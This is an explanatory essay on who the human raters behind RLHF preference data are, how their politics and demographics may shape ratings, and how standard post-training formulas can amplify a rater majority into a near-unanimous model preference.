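*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic chose its raters. The company mostly recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It kept those who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model, rather than selecting raters by agreement. The researchers guessed that such people would also have better judgment. They largely let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but told them not to reward lies.

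When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the raters', the two matched only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This panel therefore resembled the people who hired it less closely, though it still reflected their taste in writing, which probably favoured people with more education. Of the 28 regular raters who answered Anthropic's survey, 20 had a degree, 23 were between 25 and 44, and nobody was over 54.

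Anthropic also surveyed 115 people from its wider pool. About 64% had a degree, while the national figure is 33%, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic paper that used this pool. Only one of the 115 was Hispanic, compared with about 19% of Americans. The questionnaire covered sexual orientation and several kinds of disability, but not politics or religion.

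Even a political survey of the whole pool might have misrepresented the views behind the data, because a few people did most of the work. A survey would count everyone equally, but raters who make more judgments have more influence on a reward model. At the start of Anthropic's project, about 20 raters produced around 80% of the data. In the red-teaming study, where workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, about 50 of the roughly 300 workers produced 80% of the attempts.

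With so few people, chance alone can produce a lopsided panel. If a company picked 20 people at random from a pool split evenly between left and right, at least 13 of them would be on the same side about one time in four. The panel could lean either way, and the company wouldn't know unless it asked the members about their politics.

### The politics of the crowd platforms

Anthropic recruited MTurk workers who had Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which is meant to identify reliable workers. *A political spectrograph*, a study of how Americans place political statements on a left-right scale, gives a hint about this group's politics. Its pilot sample of 166 Masters workers and 130 volunteers was significantly more liberal and Democratic than the country, though 90 of the volunteers were undergraduates, who may account for some of the difference.

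Other samples from MTurk also lean left. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which tested whether crowds can spot misinformation, reports on 200 American workers, of whom 46% were Democrats and 28% Republicans. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by 33% to 16%. Yet 40% of the workers supported a wall on the southern border, so some supporters must have been people who didn't call themselves Republicans. A rater's party is therefore an imperfect guide to how they would judge an answer about immigration.

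Many researchers now prefer Prolific, a platform built for academic studies, but its users don't seem to be more conservative than MTurk's. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) collected fairness judgments on both platforms, and its Prolific sample was less conservative and less educated than its MTurk sample.

The most useful recent comparison is *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a sample that the polling company Ipsos and others had recruited to match the census. For the Prolific group, they used the "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex and ethnicity.

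| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideology (1 = very liberal, 5 = very conservative) | 2.83 | 3.14 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 51% | 39% |
| Had talked with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |

The political gap is modest. The average Prolific participant was slightly on the liberal side of moderate, and the average Ipsos participant was slightly on the conservative side. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. It is much smaller than the gap between American bioethicists and the public. Someone who hires raters on Prolific will get many conservatives, but a smaller share than in the country as a whole. The difference in experience with AI is much larger and may matter more for how people judge a chatbot's tone.

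The leftward lean doesn't seem to be limited to American users. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) recruited 616 people in Britain through Prolific and compared their party affiliation with the 2024 general election results. Labour supporters made up 49% of the sample, against 35% of the vote, and Conservatives made up 19%, against 23%. Some of the difference may come from comparing affiliation with votes, which aren't the same thing.

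People who work on these platforms also differ from the public in age and where they live. *Mintaka* (2022), a language dataset built with MTurk workers, includes a survey of 400 of them. Only 2% were aged 18 to 24 and 72% were between 25 and 44, so the pool was short of both students and pensioners. About 85% lived in cities or suburbs. A panel like this might judge an answer about farm subsidies or state pensions differently from the people most affected, whichever party its members support.

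### Can a developer correct the lean?

The obvious fix is to recruit by party. *Religious affiliation seldom seems to influence hiring or competence ratings* drew a third of its American sample each from liberals, moderates and conservatives, because liberals were heavily over-represented on Prolific. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) did much the same with a final sample of 3,868. The platform therefore has enough conservatives for a balanced panel of thousands, and a developer who needs 40 raters could find 13 conservatives there.

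Party quotas can still leave some of a pool's political lean in place. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) used quotas for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and independents made up 43% of its American sample. Many of those independents said they generally leaned towards the Democrats, and counting them as Democrats raised the party's share above its quota.

A sample that matches the public on party may not match it on religion. *Chain of Alignment* (2024), which used public opinion to write rules for language models, matched its Prolific participants to the American public on age, gender and party. Protestants still made up 31% of the sample, compared with 46% of the public, and Hispanic people made up 6%, compared with 19%. If religion predicts raters' views on abortion or euthanasia as well as it predicts bioethicists' views, a panel matched on party could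 still be more permissive than the public on both.

Another option is to weight raters' judgments so that the panel matches the public on age and education. Young people and graduates are more liberal than average in the United States, so this ought to help. But age can't explain much of the gap Pauketat and colleagues found, since 32% of their Prolific sample was under 35, compared with 29% nationally.

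Education explains a bit more. The Prolific sample had 13 percentage points more graduates than the Ipsos sample. Even on the generous assumption that graduates were a full point more liberal than everyone else on the five-point scale, the extra graduates would account for only 0.13 of the 0.31 gap. This rough calculation leaves out religion and much else, but it suggests that most of the lean would remain after adjusting for age and education.

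Pauketat and colleagues did this analysis properly for attitudes to AI. Differences in demographics, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap between the two samples in moral concern for AI systems. For several other attitudes, adjusting for these differences would have widened the gap. People who sign up for online studies apparently differ from other people in ways that standard questions don't capture. The Ipsos respondents may differ in such ways too, since they also came from online panels, and neither sample includes people who would never join one.

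Quotas are still worth having. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared 13,053 people from nine online sources and found that samples with demographic quotas were closer to the population on demographics and on other measures. These samples often gave lower-quality responses, on measures such as attention, effort and honesty. Two attention checks early in the study improved quality without making the sample less representative. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose between careful raters and typical ones, at least for short surveys. People who are willing to rate long conversations all day may be less typical.

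A developer would first have to notice the problem. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), the standard participant data that researchers could download from Prolific in June 2025 included age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and employment, but not politics. A developer could ask for this information, since the balanced studies show that Prolific can select people by their political views.

### Outsourced workers and specialists

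All of this describes people who sign up on platforms, mostly in the United States and Britain. Developers also buy ratings from outsourcing companies, and much less is known about their workers. Scale AI, one of the two suppliers for InstructGPT, recruited people in the Philippines, Kenya and elsewhere through a subsidiary called Remotasks. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyans working for OpenAI through the outsourcing company Sama earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Those labels helped train a filter for toxic text, so they weren't preference data in the usual sense, but they still affected what a model could say.

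The InstructGPT survey is one of the few published sources of information about an international panel. American party labels probably describe such raters as poorly as they describe outsourced moderators, and the raters have a similar incentive to choose the answer they think the client wants. That incentive would make their ratings depend less on their own politics and more on the client's.

As models improved, ordinary raters could no longer tell which of two proofs or diagnoses was correct, so companies such as Surge AI, Mercor and Scale AI began to recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and people with doctorates. In the United States, people with postgraduate degrees are more likely to vote Democratic, so this change may have moved panels further to the left. It may also have made their political lean less important, because a cardiologist who checks advice about heart drugs has few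 chances to express a view on immigration. The lean is more likely to affect ratings when the specialist's subject is politically contested, such as when a lawyer has to decide which of two summaries of a Supreme Court decision on abortion describes the dissent fairly.

No large developer appears to have published the politics of its raters, whether specialists or not. The 2022 papers from OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving even the raters' age and education. Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes them as workers engaged through data platforms, which doesn't show where they live or what their backgrounds are. Developers have some reasons for not publishing more. Suppliers often do the hiring, so a developer may not know who the raters are, and workers may not want to tell an employer how they vote. An anonymous survey would address the workers' concern, and both OpenAI and Anthropic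 have run anonymous surveys before.

### Research datasets that record who the rater was

Some academic datasets record who made each judgment. For PRISM, released in 2024, researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. The participants talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones, and scored the answers. PRISM links each score to details such as the person's age, education, religion, ethnicity and country, so researchers can check whether religious and non-religious people prefer different models. In commercial datasets, this information is usually missing or private.

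For DICES, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2023, raters in the United States and India read conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Many people rated each conversation, so researchers can distinguish disagreement between groups, such as men and women, from ordinary disagreement between individuals.

Both datasets are better for studying how a rater's background affects a judgment than for estimating who works on commercial models. PRISM's participants volunteered for an academic study and could score answers by their own standards. A commercial rater has usually passed a test, follows a rulebook and can lose the work for departing from it too often. Differences between groups may therefore be larger in PRISM than in a company's preference data. Neither dataset records party or ideology, so a researcher who wants to compare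 liberals with conservatives has to use a stand-in such as religion, or recruit new raters and ask about their politics.

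## Do raters of different politics rate the same text differently?

Raters of different politics sometimes rate the same text differently, and much depends on the topic and on what researchers ask them to do. In the study by Ali and colleagues, liberals and conservatives gave similar toxicity ratings to answers about gender. Other researchers, nearly all working with Americans, have found large gaps in how raters judged posts about race and in what they thought a website should take down.

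### Offensive posts

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans on MTurk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Of the raters, 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swearwords. The researchers didn't define "racist" or "offensive" because they wanted the raters' own perceptions. They also measured the raters' beliefs, partly with a psychological scale for racist beliefs.

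The table shows how two of these traits correlated with each person's average rating. A negative number means that people with more of the trait gave lower ratings.

| Posts and question | Conservatism | Racist beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black posts: how racist? | −0.44 | −0.57 |
| Anti-Black posts: how offensive? | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| African American English: how racist? | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.09 |
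| Swearing: how offensive? | 0.17 | not significant |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that goes with the trait, so politics accounts for about 19% of the differences in ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were. It accounts for only 3% of the differences over swearing, where conservatives were stricter. A conservative panel therefore wouldn't tend to be more lenient than a liberal one on every kind of post.

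Some of the gap on race probably comes from the choice of posts. One read "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference", which few people would defend. Another asked why there is no white history month, which is closer to an ordinary political complaint, and people who share the complaint are less likely to see prejudice in it. The scale for racist beliefs also overlaps with political opinion. One item is about whether discrimination against minorities is still a problem in the United States, and scores on the scale correlated with conservatism at 0.70, so the study can't cleanly separate prejudice from political opinion. This may not matter much to a developer, because either one would change the panel's scores.

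In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, which is closer to how companies collect labels. People who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Sap and colleagues did not report a significant association between politics and the ratings of those posts, but conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

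Sap and colleagues also compared the second group's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Group averages and individual raters

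It would be a mistake to conclude from these averages that a company can predict a rater's scores from how the rater votes. Inferring what an individual does from the average of a group is called the *ecological fallacy*. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives rate the same post from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive):

| Rating | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
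| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Liberals and conservatives differ in their average ratings, but raters within each group differ much more. Variance, the usual measure of spread, is 1.56 within each group, and the gap between the two averages adds only 0.04. Politics therefore accounts for 2.5% of the total variance of 1.60. If one liberal and one conservative were picked at random, the liberal would give the higher rating 48% of the time, the conservative would give the higher rating 31% of the time, and they would tie 21% of the time.

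*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten sets of subjective ratings, such as toxicity and politeness, along with the raters' recorded traits, which always included demographics and sometimes attitudes. These traits never explained more than 10.6% of the variance in ratings. In the data from Sap and colleagues, they explained 4.5%, while differences between the posts explained about 57%, so the traits accounted for only about a tenth of the remaining variance. Similar traits explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

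*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski et al., 2023) tested whether knowing a rater's group helps to predict their ratings. The study trained a model on toxicity judgments from 5,002 Americans, with a separate component for each rater, then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. These didn't significantly improve the predictions, and randomly assigned groups worked as well as real ones. However, the model had an average of about 22 judgments from each person, so it could learn individual habits directly. Group labels might still help with a new rater. The study also didn't test politics, which may predict some ratings better than gender or age does.

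Raters' traits can explain a larger share of the variance when people report their feelings. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13% of the variance in how stirred up people felt. Adding the readers' traits raised this to 29%.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, found that raters' ideology was related to how they labelled speculation and hate speech in posts about the 2024 US election. But they had only 34 raters, and individuals vary so much that a few unusual people could produce such a pattern.

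The panel's politics still matter, because a shared lean doesn't cancel out as a panel grows, the way individual quirks tend to. If a website removed every post with an average above 3, the liberals in the example would remove this post and the conservatives would keep it, even though politics explains only 2.5% of the variance. A less lopsided panel, with 70 liberals and 30 conservatives, would average 3.08, compared with 3.0 for an even split, so the imbalance would change the outcome only for posts very close to the cutoff.

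### Politically mixed teams

If raters' political biases cancel out, a mixed group should judge more accurately than a one-sided one. Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*. They told American MTurk workers that a real website was banning all political content and needed moderators. Each worker judged whether ten tweets were political, and these answers could be checked against the earlier judgments of two experts. The tweets came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign, some of which targeted liberals, some conservatives, and others shared news.

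A worker's party made no significant difference to their individual chance of answering correctly. The study then combined the answers of two or three workers who had seen the same tweets, and counted a tweet as political if anyone on the team thought it was. Teams with mixed affiliations had more than twice the odds of being right, compared with one-sided teams. For a news-sharing tweet judged without a written policy, the accuracy estimated from the statistical model was about 83% for a one-sided team and 92% for a mixed one.

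There are several reasons to be cautious about that result:

- Teams of three are more likely than pairs to be mixed, and the analysis didn't adjust for team size. Some of the benefit may have come from having an extra person.
- The teams caught far fewer of the political tweets than individuals did (around 40%, compared with about 70%). This is odd, because counting a single "yes" should catch more of them.
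- The study reports 468 participants after exclusions, but 190 of the original 627 workers had refused consent, which leaves at most 437.

How answers are combined also matters. Majority voting, the more common method, was no more precise than individual workers, so the researchers compared mixed and one-sided teams only under the rule that one "yes" is enough. A developer who takes the majority answer from a mixed panel can't assume the same benefit.

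### Agreeing about what is worse, but not about what to remove

People can agree on which of two posts is worse but disagree about whether to remove either. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, showed 3,357 Americans descriptions of hateful posts and asked what they would do if they ran the platform. Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to remove attacks on Black or Jewish people than attacks on White people, and both were stricter about more severe language. The main exception to this agreement was that only Democrats were more likely to remove attacks on Palestinians than attacks on White people. But Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to remove most kinds of post, including attacks on White people.

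The gap remains even when Democrats and Republicans agree on the facts. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 Democrats and Republicans headlines and told them that fact-checkers had found these false. Democrats wanted to remove 69% of the headlines and Republicans 34%. Among people who accepted that a headline was false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely to want it removed. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also reports that partisan differences persisted among people with accurate beliefs.

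In the study by Appel and colleagues, Democrats were less willing to remove false headlines that suited their own side (64%) than those that suited the other side (75%). Republicans were equally willing to remove both kinds. A panel of only Democrats would therefore probably remove more headlines overall, but be somewhat more lenient toward those that suited Democrats.

This matters for language models because preference data record which answer is better, not whether either is acceptable. If asked which of two answers is less hateful, Democrats and Republicans should often choose the same one. They would disagree more often if asked whether an answer was too hateful to show at all. But when neither of two answers about gun control is hateful, raters may prefer the one closer to their own views.

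### Applying a rule

Detailed instructions can make raters rely much less on personal opinion. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave their personal view, another got a short definition of hate speech, and the third got detailed guidelines. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

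| Instruction | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 74% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The short definition did no better than no definition. Röttger and colleagues didn't compare liberals with conservatives, but when raters agree 94% of the time, politics can't account for much disagreement. The raters may still all be applying the same politically slanted rule.

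The moderation experiment by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues had a similar result. When workers just answered the question "Is this political?", 81% of the tweets that Republicans flagged really were political, compared with 72% of those that Democrats flagged. When workers applied Twitter's written policy instead, the figures were 79% and 78%.

The definition of bias that raters are given can also affect their ratings more than their politics does. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans different definitions of bias and asked them to rate news articles on a six-point scale. Ratings of "linguistic bias" were about 0.8 points higher when the definition concerned loaded words than when it concerned demeaning labels. Different definitions of "political bias" changed ratings by at most 0.2 points. The raters' political orientation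 had an effect of less than 0.1 points in every category.

That last result is weaker evidence than it looks because it averages over articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals saw more bias in the right-wing articles and conservatives saw more in the left-wing ones, the two effects could cancel out.

Raters also seem to differ less by party when a question is more factual. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled online comments about COVID-19 vaccination. Party affected how they labelled a comment's subject, but not whether they thought the writer was vaccinated or regretted it. Even on the subject labels, Democrats and Republicans agreed with each other about as often as either group agreed with independents.

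### Which raters does a model resemble?

When a model labels content in place of people, its judgments may be closer to those of some groups than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four small models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family, with human raters on four datasets on hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments.

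Lai and colleagues scored how far each human rating was from the ratings to which the model gave high probability, and summarised each person's scores in three numbers. They then summarised the model in the same way, using only cases in which it chose a label that no human rater had chosen. They called this summary the Ghost Annotator and looked for the people whose summaries were closest to it. Every comparison used people from the same dataset, the only one with a balanced enough mix of raters. Lai and colleagues grouped these people by age, gender and region, but not by politics.

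When the model's summary came from the same dataset as the raters, the closest group differed between models. For the larger Llama model, it was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, 35% of whom were in the closest quarter of all raters. That share would be about 25% for a group no closer than average. For the smaller Llama model, the closest group was men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural region (34%). Young men from sub-Saharan Africa were the second-closest group to the larger model (27%) and the furthest from the smaller one (13%).

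When the summaries came from the other three datasets, all four models gave nearly identical results. The women from Oceania were always closest (28–29%) and the young men from sub-Saharan Africa furthest (21–22%).

Lai and colleagues suspect that the models share a bias from similar training text, but a three-number summary may also be too crude to tell the models apart. The changing results on the first dataset could be partly noise. About 32 people rated each text there, so somebody had usually chosen the model's label, which left fewer cases for the summary. A claim that "models label like" some group should therefore name the model and the dataset. This study provides no evidence about whether any of the models label like Democrats or Republicans.

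### Where to expect an effect

Raters' politics probably affect their ratings least on tasks like checking code or summaries, and most when they use their own standards to judge whether text about race, immigration or misinformation is acceptable. Anthropic's early crowdworkers largely decided for themselves what "harmful" meant, which left more room for their politics to affect their ratings than a detailed policy would have.

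The effect also depends on how one-sided the panel is. The modest liberal lean of a platform like Prolific should change relatively few outcomes, but Sap and colleagues note that the creators of some hate-speech datasets deliberately selected workers for their liberal views. A safety filter trained on such a dataset could have a much stronger liberal lean than the developer's own raters.

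## How does a majority among raters become a stronger majority in the model?

If 55% of raters prefer one kind of answer, a model trained on their choices may give that kind of answer much more than 55% of the time. The standard formulas of post-training have this effect even if nobody intends to favour the majority. These formulas assume unlimited data and training that runs to completion, so they show which way training pushes a model but can't predict what any particular model will do.

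In the earlier gun question, answers of kind A open with the number of gun deaths, and answers of kind B open with the constitutional right to bear arms. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of liberal raters and 30% of conservative raters prefer A. On a panel that is 70% liberal and 30% conservative, the share preferring A is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. On an evenly split panel, it is 55%.

### From votes to scores

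Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of many two-way contests into a score for each contestant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it like this, where r(A) is the reward for answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Call this probability p. The odds on A are p divided by 1 − p, and on the right-hand side that division leaves exp(r(A) − r(B)). Taking logarithms gives the gap between the two rewards:

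r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

For the mostly liberal panel, the odds are 65 to 35, or 1.86, so the gap is 0.62. For the balanced panel, the odds are 1.22 and the gap is 0.20. The gap depends on the share of raters who chose A, not on who they were or how much they cared.

### From scores to answers

RLHF maximises the average reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Call the weight on that penalty b. If p_base(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the best solution is:

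p(y) is proportional to p_base(y) × exp(r(y) / b)

"Proportional" means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A small b means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization. Papers usually write b as β, though some use β for its inverse. The starting model has usually been trained on example answers already, so it isn't strictly a base model. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO trains toward the same solution, so a developer can't avoid the effect by skipping the reward model.

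With only two answers, the two formulas combine into one:

odds on A in the model = odds on A in the starting model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

When b is 0.1, training raises the panel's odds to the tenth power. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove an equivalent result and report that developers typically choose values of b between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, an 80% majority among raters becomes a 99.9999% majority in the model.

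If the starting model is evenly divided, the mostly liberal panel's odds of 1.86 to 1 become about 488 to 1, and the model gives A 99.8% of the time. The balanced panel's odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the model gives A 88% of the time. The table shows how often the model gives A for other values of b, and for a starting model that gives A only 30% of the time.

| b | 70% liberal panel, even start | Balanced panel, even start | Balanced panel, 30% start |
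|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 55% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 73% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 88% | 76% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 98% | 96% |

In this example, a panel with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives still produces a model that leans towards A. Liberals are slightly more united (80 to 20) than conservatives (70 to 30), so the panel as a whole prefers A, and training enlarges that majority. If the model started out evenly divided, the developer would need a panel that was 40% liberal to keep it that way. On another question the right figure might be 55%, so no single panel could balance the model on every question.

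Under strong optimization (a small b), the side with the majority matters much more than the size of the majority, which can mislead anyone measuring a panel effect. In the table, replacing the mostly liberal panel with the balanced one changes the model by 10 percentage points when b is 1 and by more than 20 when b is 0.2, but by less than 2 when b is 0.05, because both models then give A close to 100% of the time. A researcher who compared only the two models at 0.05 might conclude that the panel hardly matters. But a panel that was 30% liberal would have a 55% majority for B, and at the same setting the model would give B 98% of the time.

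The model's final answers also depend on its starting point. When b is 1, the model reproduces the panel's shares only if it started out evenly split between the two answers. If it started out giving A 30% of the time, it ends up giving A 34% of the time, even though most of the panel prefers A. Stronger optimization gives the panel more weight relative to the starting model, but it also exaggerates the panel's majority in the model's answers.

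### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. This can happen even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, a 51% majority among raters becomes 100% in the trained model, because always giving the higher-scoring answer maximises the average reward.

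Collapse can also come from the starting model. If it gives A only 1% of the time, the balanced panel raises that to only 7% when b is 0.1, even though A has majority support. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often assigned one response an almost infinitely higher probability than the other. The reward models' preferences between the same responses were much less extreme.

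That finding isn't good evidence that the starting models had extreme opinions. A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each piece of text, so a long response is nearly always less likely than a short one. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance. They also connect their theory to the near-certain answers that some models give in opinion surveys, but theory alone can't establish what caused those answers.

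### When raters compare more than two answers

The reward model's inputs don't include whether a liberal or a conservative made a choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would mostly rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users save a little reading time, but a poorer student may miss out on a degree. Comparisons can't show that the minority has more at stake, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.

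They also prove that, with hidden context, a reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a measure used in voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The result assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score.

The rule can reverse a majority. Suppose there is a third kind of answer, C, which gives both sides equal space, and that 55% of raters rank the answers A, C, B, while the other 45% rank them C, B, A.

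| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (gun deaths first) | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B (right to bear arms first) | 45% | – | 0% | 22.5% |
| C (both sides) | 45% | 100% | – | 72.5% |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the others, but C gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and b is 0.1, it would end up giving C about 99.5% of the time. If the developer had never shown the raters B, which none of them ranks first, the model would have given A 88% of the time.

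So the result depends on which answers are available for comparison, and those usually come from the model itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats post-training as a kind of election, notes that a model may also produce many paraphrases of one answer, which can change the rewards of other answers even though no rater has changed their mind. The survey also notes the classic complaint that the Borda count favours bland answers over ones that people either love or hate. Many developers might consider that an advantage in an assistant that answers political questions.

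Raters could also exploit the rule. If the 55% pretended to prefer B to C, C's Borda count would fall to 45% and A would come first. Paid raters would have to know how others were voting to do this reliably, so the risk is probably greater when a developer collects feedback from the public.

### Majority voting before training

Some developers ask several people to judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice as standard. It enlarges majorities before training starts. If three raters from the balanced panel vote on each pair, A wins about 57% of the pairs, compared with 55% when one rater judges each pair. With b at 0.1 and an even start, the model then gives A about 95% of the time instead of 88%. If the whole panel votes on each pair, A wins every time, and the data don't record that 45% of raters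 disagreed.

Halpern and colleagues point out that majority voting also changes how the reward model ranks answers. The ranking then follows the *Copeland rule*, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. In the example with three answers, A wins both of its contests and comes first. The same raters' opinions therefore produce a model that favours C if the developer keeps every judgment, and A if the developer takes a majority vote first. It is hard to call either method neutral, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work that treats choosing between such methods as a decision about values.

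Majority voting can't explain the stronger majority in every model, since only one rater judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons. In a direct comparison, Ali and colleagues found that keeping raters' disagreements reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

The most direct remedy is to change the penalty. Slocum and colleagues split it in two, with one weight for staying close to the starting model and another for keeping answers varied. If the weight on variety is 1 and the other stays at 0.1, the balanced panel and the 30% start produce a model that gives A 53% of the time instead of 76%. The quality of the text began to fall when they set the weight on variety too high, and intermediate settings worked best.

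Xiao and colleagues propose a penalty that makes the model match the reward model's probabilities exactly. Their first version made OPT-1.3B produce text that didn't read like human writing, so they restricted the matching to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. The revised method did 29% to 41% better than standard RLHF on their measure of mismatch.

Other methods stop forcing all raters into one score:

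- Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range warns the developer that raters may disagree or may be applying different standards.
- Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models so that the share preferring A matches the share of raters who do. With 20 equally weighted reward models, 11 would prefer A. The developer can then train a separate assistant on each, and let users choose one or show them several answers. This doesn't require knowing any rater's politics.
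- Nash learning trains a model whose answers hold up in head-to-head votes against those of any rival model. This helps when majorities go round in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It doesn't protect a minority when one answer beats all the others. In both examples above, Nash learning without a penalty would give A every time.

Developers shouldn't necessarily want a model that matches its panel. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes, which a model shouldn't repeat half the time. Some disagreement is also noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Enlarging the majority can filter out careless answers, which Slocum and colleagues suggest is one reason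 very varied models performed worse.

The case for keeping disagreement is stronger on questions of value, such as gun control. Even there, these methods preserve the panel's views rather than the public's. With the mostly liberal panel, a model that matched the panel perfectly would still give A 65% of the time.

### How real training differs

Developers train a reward model on a few judgments about each of many questions, not on thousands of votes on the same two answers about guns. The model generalises from these judgments, so its score for an answer about guns may depend partly on what raters thought about immigration or even essay style. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored divided pairs much as they scored pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every individual judgment. In such cases the gap between A and B could be larger than the formula implies, which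 could make the model even more one-sided. But more than 75% of the disagreements they studied involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request, rather than politics.

Generalisation can also produce results that no voting rule would allow. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that some simple reward models can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The starting model can also influence the result twice, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama favoured different values even after the same training on the same preference data.

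Training also stops before it reaches the solution in the formula, and developers have good reasons for stopping early. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that a model pushed too hard towards high rewards may output nonsense. Stopping early should leave the balanced panel's model between 50% and 88%, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this only reduces the bias, because training still moves towards the same solution. The value of b is also hard to interpret on its own, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving b.

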